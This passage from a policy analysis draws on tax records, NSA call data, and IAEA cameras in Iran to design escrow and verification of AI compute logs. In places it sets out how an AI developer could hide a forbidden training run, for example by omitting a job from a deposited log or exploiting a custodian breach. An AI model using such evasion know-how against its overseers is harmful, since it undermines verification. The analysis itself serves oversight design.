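A software supplier wants to keep its customer, so it has little to gain from depositing bad code, and carelessness probably causes most faulty deposits. The customer also has the finished program, so an engineer can build the deposited code and check whether it produces the same program. Domain records can be checked too, because anyone can look up whether a name works, and its owner will complain if it disappears.

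An AI company that has broken a rule wants a deposit that passes every test and still conceals the violation. It could achieve that by leaving out mchen's job, because the remaining rows would all be genuine. A signed statement that the log is complete, like the one registries send to ICANN, would expose the company to penalties if someone found the missing job, but would not help anyone find it. To find it, the custodian would have to compare the log regularly with independent measurements of the chips, which software escrow agents have no experience doing.

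The customer also knows when to ask for a release, because the supplier has stopped responding. A company secretly training a model may keep responding and publishing its reports on time, so a verifier cannot wait for a visible failure.

Finally, customers and verifiers need different parts of the archive. A customer wants the latest working version and has little use for older ones. A verifier investigating a newly discovered model may need one row from 14 months ago, which an escrow agent following ICANN's one-year rule could have deleted two months ago.

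## Tax records held by a government agency

A government could also make companies file their compute logs with one of its own agencies, as they already file tax returns. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) holds sensitive records on most American adults and businesses without having negotiated a contract with any of them. Unlike an escrow agent, the IRS both holds the records and uses them itself to check what people owe. Its head answers to the president.

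Section 6103 of the tax code makes the records secret by default. It lists exceptions that let others see them, each with its own conditions, much as an escrow agreement lists conditions for release.

### Nixon and the law of 1976

Before 1976, federal law classed tax returns as public records, but the president decided by executive order who could inspect them. In January 1973 President Nixon opened the returns of about three million farmers to the Department of Agriculture, which wanted them for statistics. He revoked the order in 1974 after protests in Congress. His staff had also tried to use the IRS against political opponents. In September 1972 the White House counsel, John Dean, gave the head of the IRS, Johnnie Walters, a list of 490 supporters of Nixon's election rival and asked him to investigate them. Walters consulted the Treasury secretary, took no action and locked the list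 in a safe.

Congress rewrote section 6103 in the Tax Reform Act of 1976, partly to curtail the president's access to tax records (Congressional Research Service, 2019). Walters had protected the records by choice, and another official might not have.

The U.S. Code's *Confidentiality and disclosure of returns and return information* bars federal employees, and many outsiders who receive tax data, from disclosing it unless the tax code authorizes them to. The ban continues after they leave their jobs. It covers returns and almost everything else the IRS knows about a taxpayer, including whether they are under investigation. The IRS can still publish statistics, because the ban exempts data that cannot identify a taxpayer even indirectly. This exemption would be much less useful for compute logs, because only a few companies train the most advanced models, and a national total could reveal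 a good deal about each of them.

### Who can open the records

The conditions depend on who is asking and what they want. These are the main ones:

| Who wants the records | Who decides | What the request needs |
|---|---|---|
| IRS and Treasury staff doing tax work | Nobody outside the agency | A job that requires the records |
| A state tax agency | The IRS, after the agency's head asks in writing | The names of the staff who will read them, who may not include the governor |
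| Federal investigators of a non-tax crime who want the return itself | A federal judge | Evidence of a specific crime and a need for the return |
| The same investigators, if they want only a name and address or what the IRS learned from others | The IRS | The taxpayer's name and address, the tax period, the law they are enforcing and the reason |
| Law enforcement in an emergency | The IRS | An imminent danger of death or physical injury |
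| The tax committees of Congress | The committee's chair | A written request |
| Other committees of Congress | The House or the Senate, by resolution | The purpose, and a finding that no other source is reasonably available |
| The president | The president, who must sign personally | The taxpayer's name and the reason, followed by a report to Congress |

The judge's order is the strictest of these conditions. A senior Justice Department official must approve the application, and the government must convince the judge that there is reasonable cause to believe that someone has committed a specific crime and that the return may be relevant to it. The government must also show that investigators want the return only for a federal criminal case about that crime and cannot reasonably get the information elsewhere. The judge hears only the government's side, so the taxpayer cannot object.

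A similar test would suit the release of mchen's code to a prosecutor who already had evidence of a forbidden training run. It would not work for routine checks, because a verifier often opens logs to find out whether anyone has broken a rule. For the same reason, the IRS does not need a judge's permission to audit a return.

Congress can obtain tax returns more easily. The Congressional Research Service's *Disclosure of Federal Tax Return Information to Congressional Committees* notes that the three tax committees face fewer procedural requirements than other committees, and fewer restrictions on how they use the data. By law, the Treasury "shall furnish" any return that one of their chairs requests in writing. In April 2019 the chair of the House Ways and Means Committee requested several years of President Trump's returns. The Treasury, led by a Trump appointee, refused, arguing that the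 committee had no legitimate legislative purpose. The committee received the returns on 30 November 2022, after the Supreme Court declined to intervene and about five weeks before Republicans took control of the House.

The release condition was very clearly worded, but the holder answered to the person whose records the committee wanted. The law set no deadline and no penalty for delay. A government agency that held compute logs might be just as slow to release those of a company close to the government or of the government's own AI projects.

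Some smaller exceptions would be dangerous to copy. Anyone who owns at least 1 percent of a company's shares can ask in writing to see its tax return. A similar rule for compute logs could let a large shareholder read a competitor's log. Google and Amazon, for example, develop their own models and have both invested in Anthropic.

### Checks on the agencies that receive the data

IRS secrecy does little to protect tax data if an agency that receives the data is careless with it. Section 6103(p)(4) requires most government recipients to keep a record of requests and disclosures, store the data securely, and restrict it to staff who need it. They must also report on their precautions and return or destroy the data after use. The IRS can stop sending data to an agency that fails to comply.

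IRS Publication 1075 turns these duties into detailed security rules. The IRS reviews each recipient on site about every three years and lists the problems it finds. Twice a year, the recipient must then send the IRS a plan that responds to every problem and gives the date of each fix, with evidence for the serious problems. A custodian of compute logs would need similar rules for every regulator or court expert who received a copy.

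The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) checks the IRS. It belongs to the Treasury but has its own investigators and publishes its reports. TIGTA's *The IRS Cannot Readily Identify All Federal Tax Information Data-Sharing Agreements* (2026) found 1,124 agreements under which outsiders receive tax data, mostly for state and local tax collection. The IRS's main library of agreements was missing 30 of these because other divisions had made them and failed to notify the privacy office as required. The IT office knew of another 27 contracts that gave companies tax data, but the contracting office could not identify such contracts. The IRS agreed to build a central database.

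The IRS also has to report every year how often it discloses taxpayers' information. It counted more than 35 billion disclosures for 2024 and, according to TIGTA, 18.2 million for 2025. A fall of more than 99.9 percent probably means that somebody changed the counting method or made a mistake. The public can therefore learn little from the totals about whether the IRS is sharing more than it used to. A custodian of compute logs would deal with only a few dozen operators, so it could list each release separately.

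The U.S. Code's *Unauthorized disclosure of information* makes it a crime for federal employees and IRS contractors to disclose tax records without authority, even after they leave their jobs. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Reading someone's records without a proper reason is also a crime, though a lesser one, even if the reader tells nobody.

Taxpayers can also sue for $1,000 for each unlawful inspection or disclosure, or for their actual losses if those are larger, plus punitive damages if the offender acted willfully or with gross negligence. But the government is liable only for its own officers and employees. If the offender is anyone else, such as a contractor, the taxpayer has to sue that person, who may have little money to pay. An escrow agreement could avoid this problem by making the custodian liable for its contractors.

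### The contractor who took the returns

Charles Littlejohn worked on IRS contracts for the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton. According to prosecutors, he returned to the firm in 2017 hoping to get Trump's tax returns. Searching for Trump by name might have attracted attention, so he ran broader searches that he knew would include Trump's records. He uploaded the results to a private website to avoid the controls on large transfers.

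He gave Trump's records to the *New York Times*, which began publishing stories based on them in September 2020. He then took the records of thousands of the richest Americans and sent them to ProPublica, an investigative news organization, whose series began in June 2021. There is no public evidence that the IRS noticed either theft before the articles appeared.

Prosecutors charged Littlejohn in September 2023, three years after the first story. He pleaded guilty to one count, and in January 2024 Judge Ana Reyes sentenced him to five years in prison, the maximum. An appeals court upheld the sentence on 17 July 2026, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *IRS consultant charged with leaking tax returns to two news outlets*.

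The IRS needed even longer to work out whose records Littlejohn had taken. When he was sentenced, the Justice Department's *Former IRS Contractor Sentenced for Disclosing Tax Return Information to News Organizations* referred to thousands of returns. Later in 2024 the IRS said more than 70,000 taxpayers were affected, and by early 2025 it had notified 405,427, about nine in ten of them businesses.

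Ken Griffin, a hedge fund billionaire whose records ProPublica had used, sued the IRS over the leak. The two sides argued over whether Littlejohn counted as a government employee. They settled in June 2024, and the IRS publicly apologized to Griffin and the other victims. In January 2026 the Treasury canceled its 31 contracts with Booz Allen because of the leak.

Three days later, Trump, two of his sons and the Trump Organization sued the IRS and the Treasury for at least $10 billion. According to Thomson Reuters, they argued that each view of an article containing the leaked data was a separate $1,000 violation. At that rate, $10 billion would require ten million views. A judge dismissed the case on 18 May 2026 at Trump's request. Michigan Public's *Judge dismisses Trump's IRS lawsuit, paving the way for a settlement* (2026) calls the lawsuit the first known case of a president suing the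 government he leads. Hours after Trump asked to drop the lawsuit, the Justice Department announced, as part of a settlement, a $1.7 billion "anti-weaponization fund" to settle and pay other cases.

The right to sue is a poor check on a careless holder if the person suing also controls the holder, because nobody in the case has a strong reason to defend public money or find out what went wrong. The same conflict could arise if a government sued its own agency over a leak of logs from a state AI laboratory.

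Littlejohn's job already gave him access to tax records, so he did not need to get around section 6103's conditions for release, and the threat of prison did not stop him. The IRS cannot lock its records away, because thousands of employees and contractors need them to process returns, answer letters and run audits. An escrow custodian has no such daily need, so it can keep the logs under a split key and run its deposit checks in a sealed room. If it has to let staff read entries, it should watch for suspicious searches and also limit how many records one person can reach for a given task, because a broad search such as "all GB200 jobs in March" would include mchen's job without naming mchen.

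### 1.28 million requests for an address

On 7 April 2025, the secretaries of the Treasury and of Homeland Security signed an agreement to give tax records to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports immigrants. ICE wanted the current addresses of people whom courts had ordered to leave the country. Many immigrants without legal status file tax returns, and the IRS had told them for years that it did not share their data for immigration enforcement.

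The two departments relied on the easier of the two routes for non-tax crimes. Failing to leave after a final removal order can be a crime, so ICE could say that it was investigating one. Section 6103 normally requires a judge's order for information taxpayers gave the IRS themselves. For this route, however, a taxpayer's identity, including the mailing address, does not count as such information, so ICE could ask the IRS directly. The IRS had long read the law differently, and its manual stated in 2025 that "Requests for addresses only are invalid."

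Bloomberg Government's *IRS Mistakenly Shares Data on Thousands of Immigrants With ICE* (2026) reports that a series of senior leaders left the IRS after the deal. The work still went ahead, although under Nixon one unwilling official had been enough to stop a request.

On 27 June 2025 ICE sent the IRS a file with about 1.28 million names. At ten minutes per name, checking them by hand would have taken one employee more than 100 years of full-time work. The IRS wrote a computer program to check them instead, and on 7 August gave ICE 47,289 addresses, 3.7 percent of those requested.

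The law requires the requesting agency to supply the taxpayer's address, even if it is out of date, which makes it harder to ask about people the agency can barely identify. The program checked only that the address field contained a number with five or nine digits, like a postal code. TIGTA's *The IRS Provided Addresses for Nearly 47,000 Persons to Immigration and Customs Enforcement* (2026) found that the program accepted entries such as "Failed to provide" followed by a nonexistent code. The program could also mistake a five-digit house number for a postal code.

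The program made about 90 percent of its matches by name and taxpayer number, without comparing the two agencies' addresses. For people without a number, it required an exact address match, so it could reject someone because one file had "AVE" and the other had "AVE." with a period. The IRS later estimated that ICE's address was incomplete or insufficient in fewer than 5 percent of the cases the IRS had answered, which would be at most about 2,360 people.

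The law also limits the data to officials who are "personally and directly engaged" in the investigation. The government told a judge that one ICE employee had received all of the roughly 47,000 responses. To work on every case within a year, that employee would have had to handle about 190 people each working day.

### Two answers from the same appeals court

Three groups of plaintiffs went to court. Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026) sets out the rulings, the most important of which were these:

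| Date | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May 2025 | District court in Washington | Refused to block the agreement |
| 21 November 2025 | Another judge of the same court | Stopped the IRS from sharing data except in strict compliance with section 6103 |
| 5 February 2026 | District court in Massachusetts | Barred ICE and its parent department from using the data |
| 24 February 2026 | Appeals court in Washington | Upheld the ruling of May 2025 |
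| 8 September 2026 | Appeals court in Washington | Upheld the ruling of November 2025 |

The two appeals rulings answer different questions, though they look contradictory. In February the judges considered only the agreement as written, in which ICE promised to send complete requests and name the officials working on each case. Edwards (2026) wrote for the court in *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent* that the law clearly allows the IRS to disclose addresses in response to a valid request. The plaintiffs had argued that Congress never meant to allow mass requests for addresses alone. The court replied that the text contains no such limit, and gave little weight to the IRS's older interpretation.

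In September the judges found that the procedure the IRS had used probably broke the law, because it neither required ICE to supply each taxpayer's address nor limited the data to officials working on the case. The government complained that the order hindered law enforcement. According to FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE*, the court called this complaint "a gripe with Congress, not the court" and warned officials that willful disclosures could bring civil and criminal penalties.

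The government has also appealed the Massachusetts order. At a hearing on 7 October, the judges suggested that the government's reading could let it seek nearly anyone's returns, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*. News outlets had not reported a decision by early December 2026.

The court orders came too late to prevent the first release. ICE had the addresses for three and a half months before a court stopped further sharing, and for six months before a court barred it from using them. The November order now requires the IRS to notify the court before it shares data again. The appeals court approved of this requirement because an unlawful disclosure is difficult or impossible to undo. An objection period like the one in software escrow would give such notice before the first release, and could be shorter in an emergency.

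The safeguards for recipients did not stop the transfer either. The IRS had reviewed ICE's security in November 2023, when ICE was getting tax data through the Justice Department. ICE then missed three deadlines for its plan to address the findings, and the plan it sent in July 2025 gave no dates for finishing the work. The IRS sent the addresses the next month with findings still open. TIGTA blacked out the number and nature of the findings in its public report, so outsiders cannot judge how serious they were.

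ICE did not send the update due in January 2026. The IRS postponed its next site visit, scheduled for April, because a partial government shutdown had sent the responsible ICE staff home. The IRS could have withheld the data, but a mid-level safeguards office would have had to obstruct an agreement signed by the heads of two departments. A custodian's rules could make refusal automatic, so that its system releases nothing to a recipient with an overdue security repair.

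The agreement also shows that small definitions matter, such as the one that counts an address as part of a taxpayer's identity. From the user field in a compute log, an immigration agency would learn where a user such as mchen works and at what hours, though the field might look similarly harmless beside the code and the data. Many AI researchers in the United States are foreign citizens, and an escrow agreement that protected names less than code would encourage immigration agencies to request the logs.

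No statute can fully prevent a later government from finding new uses for records. The 2025 agreement relied on wording Congress had written long before, and a future Congress could widen the exceptions. As with lawsuits, an agreed deletion date would give more protection. The drafters could also cap the number of records in each release. Under such a cap, ICE could still have asked about one suspect, but not about 1.28 million people at once.

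### When the recipient is another country

Tax authorities also send records abroad. More than 100 countries automatically exchange data on bank accounts held by each other's residents, to stop people from hiding money from their home tax office. Before a country receives such data, the Global Forum on Transparency and Exchange of Information for Tax Purposes, a body based at the OECD, assesses whether that country can keep the data secret. Experts from other countries' tax authorities review its laws, its computer security and its ability to investigate and punish breaches. A country that falls short may have to send data to others without receiving any.

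The treaty behind most of these exchanges also normally limits the recipient to using the data for tax purposes. Any other use requires permission from the sending country's authorities, and that country's law must allow it. Nobody outside the US government had a comparable veto over the agreement with ICE. In an escrow between rival states, the operator's government would probably insist on a veto over any use the escrow agreement did not already cover.

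Bulgaria had been receiving data under this system when hackers broke into its National Revenue Agency in 2019. That July, Bulgarian journalists received an email with links to the stolen files, which held records on more than six million people, living and dead, in a country of about seven million. Some of the files contained information that other countries had sent. Bulgaria's data protection authority fined the revenue agency 5.1 million leva (about €2.6 million).

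Other countries stopped sending Bulgaria bank data. In October 2019 Switzerland reported that it had received data from Bulgaria and other partners but had sent them none, because they did not meet the requirements for confidentiality and security. Bulgaria still had to supply its own data, and to receive data again it had to repair its systems and convince its partners that the systems were safe.

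Withholding the next delivery of data is a stronger penalty than anything the IRS used against ICE, because each sending country can do it without anyone's permission. It cannot recover data that has already leaked. The security assessment had not prevented the breach, and reviewers see a country's systems only at the time of their visit, so they can miss a later decline in security.

The same penalty could be misused in an escrow of compute logs. If a breach at the custodian allowed operators to stop depositing logs, an operator planning a forbidden training run would welcome a breach and might even arrange one. The agreement should therefore name a reserve custodian. Until that custodian took over, the operator could keep its logs on site and send out only their fingerprints.

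After the breach, a Bulgarian woman sued the revenue agency for 1,000 leva (about €510) because she feared that someone would misuse her data. In December 2023 the European Court of Justice held that such fear can count as damage, even if nobody has misused the data yet. It also held that a successful attack does not in itself prove that the data holder's security was inadequate, but that the holder has to prove it was adequate. This is sensible, because a person whose records leaked cannot inspect the agency's computers. AI companies would have the same difficulty with a custodian's computers, and could ask for the same rule in their contract.

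## American telephone records and the choice of who keeps them

In 2013 the United States began to debate whether the agency that used records of Americans' telephone calls should also store them, as the IRS stores the tax records it uses. The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence from communications, had collected these records since 2006 under secret court orders. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed the program in June 2013, and President Obama asked five advisers to review it.

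Under the program described in *Liberty and Security in a Changing World* (Clarke, Morell and colleagues, 2013), each order ran for about 90 days and required a telephone company to hand over, every day, a record of every call on its network to, from or within the United States. The records included the two numbers and the time and length of the call, but no names, locations or conversation. The NSA kept them for five years.

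Analysts could search the database only with a number that they reasonably suspected of belonging to someone linked to a listed terrorist group, and had to be able to state the facts behind the suspicion. Two specially trained employees had to reach that finding independently, and a supervisor had to approve it. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which issued the orders, set this standard but did not review individual searches.

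The NSA broke the rules. In 2009 the court learned that for two and a half years the agency had compared incoming records with an "alert list" of phone numbers, almost 90 percent of which did not meet the standard. The NSA's director conceded that no single person had fully understood the system. The judge found the violations unintentional, but for about six months required the court's approval for each search. Congress later wrote a similar requirement into law.

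### Three possible holders

The advisers wanted the government to stop storing the records. They found no sign that officials had used the database against political opponents, but feared that a future government might do so, or that a hacker might break in. They also thought people might behave differently if they knew the government could look up whom they had called. Against these risks, the program had contributed only modestly to security, and the NSA could not point with confidence to any case that would have ended differently without it.

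The advisers recommended leaving the records with the telephone companies or giving them to a private third party, and requiring a court order for access in either case. They clearly preferred the companies, which already kept such records for billing. A federal rule required the companies to hold billing records of long-distance calls for 18 months. The NSA's director told the advisers that the agency had seriously considered this arrangement. Searching several companies' databases at once would be slower, and some companies might delete records too soon. The advisers suggested that Congress could require the companies to keep the records for up to two years, at the government's expense.

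Clarke and colleagues treated a third party as a fallback, to be created only if searches at the companies proved so inefficient that they seriously undermined the program, the program proved to be of substantial value, and Congress expressly authorized the arrangement. A single private holder would have let the NSA search one database, much as before, without owning it.

In January 2014 President Obama said that a third party holding the phone records in one consolidated database would be doing a government job at greater expense, with more legal ambiguity and perhaps less accountability. He doubted that the public would trust the third party any more than it trusted the NSA. A new holder would also have been another target for thieves. In March he proposed leaving the records with the phone companies.

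These objections are weaker for compute logs. A telephone company had little reason to hide a suspect's calls, so the government could leave the records where they were and still expect to find them. An AI developer under investigation is both the record keeper and the suspect. The closest equivalent of the telephone company is a cloud provider that rents chips to the developer and has no stake in it.

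### One approval, two steps

Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act in June 2015, a few weeks after an appeals court ruled that the old program went beyond what the law allowed. The Act banned bulk collection and left the records with the companies, without requiring them to keep anything longer than they already did. According to POGO's *The History and Future of Mass Metadata Surveillance*, the sponsors created a new way to get call records as a concession to win the intelligence agencies' support. The new method preserved contact chaining, in which analysts trace whom a suspect has called and whom those people have called.

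The new system started on 30 November 2015 and worked like this:

1. The NSA asked the court to approve a specific search term, such as a suspect's phone number. In an emergency the attorney general could approve it first.
2. The NSA sent the number to the telephone companies, which returned records of its calls. This was the first hop.
3. The NSA sent the numbers it found there back to the companies and received the records of their calls as well. It did not need a new approval for this second hop.
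4. The NSA stored the results in its own database, where analysts could search them.

The court's approval therefore controlled which records reached the NSA but not what analysts later looked up. In 2017 analysts used an estimated 31,196 terms connected to Americans to search databases containing these records, although the court had issued only 40 orders. The estimate is probably too high, because analysts often ran a group of terms through several databases at once.

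The government also had to preserve the old records for pending lawsuits, although a court order barred anyone from using them for any other purpose. OpenAI later had to preserve its chat logs for a similar reason.

### Forty orders and 534 million records

ODNI, the office that oversees American intelligence agencies, published the totals each year. The last column below shows the number of records per target, where targets are the people whose phones the court had approved.

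| Year | Orders | Targets | Records received | Records per target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 40 | 42 | 151,230,968 | 3.6 million |
| 2017 | 40 | 40 | 534,396,285 | 13.4 million |
| 2018 | 14 | 11 | 434,238,543 | 39.5 million |

The figure of 39.5 million is too high because some of the records received in 2018 came from orders the court approved in 2017. Taking the three years together reduces this problem and gives about 12 million records per target.

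One call could produce two records, one for each phone, and the NSA counted a record again if it received it twice, so the number of records is not the number of people or calls. In ODNI's example, a target's phone connects, over two hops, to six others. Each of the six connected pairs makes 500 calls, and each call produces two records, so one approval yields 6 × 500 × 2 = 6,000 records.

The same calculation explains the official totals. If every phone has *k* contacts, an approved number leads to *k* others on the first hop and *k*² on the second. If each pair makes *c* calls, the number of records is

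2*c*(*k* + *k*²).

With two contacts per phone and 500 calls per pair, this gives the 6,000 in the example. Clarke and colleagues assumed 100 contacts per phone over five years. At 500 calls per pair, one approval then yields 2 × 500 × 10,100 = 10.1 million records, not far from the real average of 12 million. The match is partly luck, since both inputs are round numbers chosen for illustration, but it shows that ordinary assumptions can produce a total in the millions.

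Almost all of the records come from the second hop. If the companies had returned only the first, the same approval would have yielded 100,000 records, about 1 percent as many. A third hop, which the NSA made in a very few cases under the old program, would have added roughly a million phone numbers.

A few very busy numbers can also raise the total far above what an average suggests. Suppose one of the target's 100 contacts is a marketing firm that calls a million people. The other 99 contacts lead to 9,900 numbers, and the firm alone leads to about 100 times as many. ODNI confirms that the totals include businesses' marketing numbers. Between 23 May and 31 December 2018, the NSA received records involving 19.4 million different phone numbers. Even if all 51 targets from 2017 and 2018 were still active, that is an average of about 380,000 numbers per target, or 38 times the 10,000 in the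 advisers' example.

Between 2016 and 2017, the number of orders stayed at 40 and the number of targets fell by two, while the number of records more than tripled. According to SC Media, an ODNI spokesman attributed the rise to changes in the number of approved search terms and in how much data the companies kept. One target can use several phones, so the number of terms could have risen even though the number of targets did not. The public could see the increase only because ODNI published the number of records as well as the number of orders.

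A release condition for compute logs could have the same flaw. Research jobs in Dean and Larsen's database are also linked, and an agreement might let a verifier see mchen's job and everything within two links of it. If each job had 100 links, the verifier could see about 10,000 other rows. If jobs that used the same dataset also counted as linked, web-mix-v9 would have the same effect as the marketing firm. Most of the company's training experiments might use that dataset, so a release meant for one suspicious job could expose most of the company's research.

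Neither a strict test for the first row nor a limit on the number of approvals would prevent this. The agreement would have to define which links count and how many steps a release may follow. The custodian could also tell whoever approves the release how many rows match a request before anybody reads them. The approver could then ask the verifier to narrow the request if it matched too many.

### Records the companies should not have sent

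In early 2018 NSA analysts noticed irregularities in the data from some telephone companies, which had supplied records that the agency had no authority to receive. The NSA could not separate these from the lawful ones, so on 23 May it began deleting every call record it had acquired under the new system, as NSA (2018) announced five weeks later. PBS's *NSA deletion of call records raising questions* (2018) put the number at more than 685 million. That is the sum of the totals for 2016 and 2017. The NSA had also received records in the first months of 2018, so the true figure was probably higher.

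The second hop made the errors worse. Glenn Gerstell, then the NSA's general counsel, explained that a wrong number from a company looked like any other number. When the NSA sent it back to the companies, they returned the call records of people with no connection to the target. The NSA tested incoming records before storing them, but it had no independent list of a suspect's real contacts to check them against.

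Two senators asked for an independent check that the bad records had been deleted. The NSA Office of the Inspector General, which is part of the agency but independent of the managers who ran the program, found that the deletion had generally succeeded. An escrow agreement would need a similar check on any verifier or court expert who had to destroy a copy.

The agreement could also make such a large deletion unnecessary by requiring each released row to carry a label naming the approval behind it and the link that led to it. The recipient could then trace an error and delete only the affected rows. A custodian could add the labels automatically when it releases the rows.

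### Fifteen reports in four years

After the deletion, the NSA sent its approved search terms to the companies again and began rebuilding the database. It suspended the program in early 2019. That August the director of national intelligence, Dan Coats, told senators that the NSA had deleted the records, citing the program's limited value, its cost and the difficulty of using companies' business records for intelligence. He still asked Congress to renew the legal authority in case the agency needed it later. Congress let it expire in March 2020.

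By then the program had cost about $100 million. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, found in its 2020 report that the NSA had produced only 15 intelligence reports from the records in four years. The NSA said a program of similar length and cost should yield thousands or tens of thousands of reports. Some of the 15 were written after attacks, including the shooting at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando in 2016, and others concerned suspected supporters of the Islamic State.

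The FBI received all 15 and later checked what they had added. Eleven repeated information already in its files, and two more contained information it had also obtained by other legal means. Only the remaining two contained anything new to the FBI. It opened an investigation based on one, and used the other to vet a person before deciding to take no further action.

The records' location was only one reason for this poor result. Suspects increasingly used messaging services that left no trace in telephone records. The NSA also knew that the data contained errors and hesitated to rely on it alone. A third-party holder would not have recovered the missing messages, though it might have caught some of the errors, but only by checking the companies' data against another source.

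The FBI could also trace a suspect's contacts more narrowly, by getting one phone's records with a grand jury subpoena or another legal tool, studying them, and then seeking separate court orders for any contacts that looked suspicious. This takes longer than collecting two hops at once, but investigators have to justify each step with what they learned from the last. A verifier could read a compute log the same way, starting with mchen's row and asking for the jobs it started only if that row gave a reason to.

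## Camera recordings from Iran's nuclear sites

Unlike the American telephone companies, Iran had many reasons to withhold its records. In 2021 it let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, keep its cameras running only if the recordings stayed in Iran. There is no public sign that IAEA inspectors have ever watched them.

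The arrangement resembled escrow in that monitoring equipment made the records, both sides sealed them, and their release depended on a future event. But it had no third-party custodian, because Iran, the state under inspection, held the only copy.

### A three-month agreement

Under a 2015 deal with six world powers, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program and closer monitoring in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed sanctions. Iran then abandoned its commitments step by step, and in December 2020 its parliament passed a law that would end the extra monitoring.

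On 21 February 2021, two days before that monitoring was due to stop, the IAEA and the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran (AEOI) reached a temporary understanding. Their *Joint Statement by the Vice-President of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021) let the agency continue "necessary" monitoring for up to three months, under a technical annex. The statement contained no condition for releasing the recordings, but the AEOI announced one separately, according to Press TV's *Iran, IAEA reach 'temporary bilateral technical understanding'* (2021). Iran would share the recordings if sanctions were fully lifted within three months, and otherwise "erase them forever". The annex remained secret, so the public could not check whether the agency had agreed to this condition.

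IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021), one of a series of reports with that title, describes the following months. On 24 May the IAEA and Iran agreed to keep the equipment running and store the recordings until 24 June. Four days later Iran wrote that it would not extend the understanding but would keep the recordings for up to a month. On 25 June the IAEA reported that Iran had not replied to a letter asking what would happen next. Iranian officials later indicated informally that the cameras were still running, so for most of the summer the agency had only their word that the recordings still existed.

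The equipment also needed servicing at least every three months, the agency's standard practice for devices that do not regularly send data to its headquarters in Vienna, and that period ran out around 24 August. On 12 September, the day before a meeting of the agency's board, Iran agreed to let inspectors service the equipment and replace the storage media. The recordings would remain in Iran under both sides' seals. The IAEA reported that inspectors did the work at every site except one between 20 and 22 September.

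### The missing recording from Karaj

The exception was a workshop at Karaj that made parts for the centrifuges that enrich uranium. An attack, reportedly by a drone, damaged it on 23 June 2021, and Iran blamed Israel. Iran removed the agency's four cameras and did not show them to inspectors until 4 September. One camera was destroyed, one was badly damaged and two looked intact. The destroyed camera's storage medium and recording unit were missing. The inspectors recovered the storage media from the other three cameras and sealed the media without examining them.

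An Iranian official said the attack had destroyed the recording, according to Press TV's *Iran official says IAEA camera memory destroyed in June attack* (2021). Iran International quoted the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, as telling reporters, "We have doubts about that." An explosion could have destroyed a storage device, but Iran had kept the remains for ten weeks before inspectors saw them. The agency had no second copy to check Iran's explanation against.

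Iran also refused to let inspectors install new cameras. *Iran Avoids IAEA Censure* (Davenport, 2021) reports that Iran's ambassador argued that the September agreement did not cover Karaj, which was still under investigation. Iranian officials claimed that outsiders could hack the cameras and use them to spy. According to The Jerusalem Post, Grossi showed reporters a similar camera in December and said that a cyberattack was impossible because the camera was not connected to a network. The IAEA also agreed to let Iranian security and judicial officials examine a sample camera.

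An AI company could also reasonably ask to inspect a sample of the verifier's device, since a device inside a data centre might collect secrets. A harmless sample would not prove that the installed device is harmless, so the verifier could supply several identical devices and let the company choose at random which to install and which to take apart.

The agency installed new cameras at Karaj later that month. By then the workshop had gone unmonitored for about six months, and the agency could not rule out that parts had been made there in that time.

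### How an inspector can trust an unseen recording

An inspector who cannot watch a recording can still check that nobody has replaced or edited it. IranWire describes the metal seals that protect the memory compartments of the agency's cameras. Each seal has a serial number on the outside and unique markings on the inside, which inspectors record before using the seal. Tampering changes the markings, so inspectors send each removed seal to headquarters, where specialists compare it with the earlier record.

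Iran and the agency also each put their own seal on the stored media, so the agency could tell whether Iran had opened them and Iran could tell whether the agency had looked at them early. The seals served much the same purpose as the fingerprint of a compute log.

A seal cannot stop the host from breaking it and destroying the recordings. The host would have to explain the loss, but the inspectors would not get the pictures back. Inspectors also have to return to the site to discover a broken seal, and they have not had access to the bombed nuclear sites since June 2025.

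An intact seal also does not show that the recording is usable. The IAEA could not find out whether the three media from Karaj held recoverable data until Iran let it open them. In November 2022 the agency said it would still have to check whether all the sealed data was genuine, complete and accurate, partly by comparing it with Iran's declarations. The arrangement had no equivalent of a deposit check. A device that both sides trusted could have checked the files and reported only whether they opened and whether any hours were missing. The agency would still have learned nothing from this check about workshops that had no cameras.

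Inspectors can learn whether machines have been used much sooner from seals than from recordings held back from them. According to Crisis Group, when Iran moved the Karaj machines to Natanz, the agency could tell from its seals, which were still in place, that the machines were not operating. It could not tell whether production had begun at another workshop, in Isfahan, because the evidence was in recordings it could not see. If an AI agreement required some chips to stay switched off, inspectors could seal those chips instead of waiting for the release of a log to learn whether anyone had used them.

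### What the agency can no longer reconstruct

On 8 June 2022, Iran told the agency that it would remove the monitoring equipment. The agency's board voted the same day to censure Iran in a separate dispute over undeclared nuclear material. Over the next three days, inspectors took down 27 cameras and two other monitoring devices and left them under seal at the sites.

The agency tries to maintain what it calls continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of material and equipment since the last reliable count. For centrifuge parts, the calculation is simple:

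current stock = last verified stock + parts made − parts used or destroyed.

A gap in production records makes every later total uncertain. The agency had no cameras at the workshops in Isfahan for about 325 days, from June 2022 to May 2023. A workshop that could make ten rotor tubes a day might have made anywhere from none to 3,250 in that time. Perfect recordings from before and after the gap would not narrow that range.

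IAEA's *Iran Turns off Twenty-Seven Cameras* (2022) warned that the agency could afford only a short interruption. Its later assessments became steadily worse.

| Assessment | What the agency thought it could still establish |
|---|---|
| IAEA, June 2022 | It might still be able to check Iran's declarations if the equipment returned within three to four weeks |
| IAEA, September 2022 | Even with complete and accurate recordings, it would have considerable difficulty confirming the stock of centrifuges and heavy water |
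| IAEA, November 2022 | It could establish a new starting point for monitoring, but this would take a long time and leave some uncertainty |
| IAEA, May 2023 | It could not restore continuity of knowledge, or rule out much higher production than it had previously observed |
| IAEA, September 2025 | It would never be able to restore its knowledge of centrifuges, their main parts, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate |

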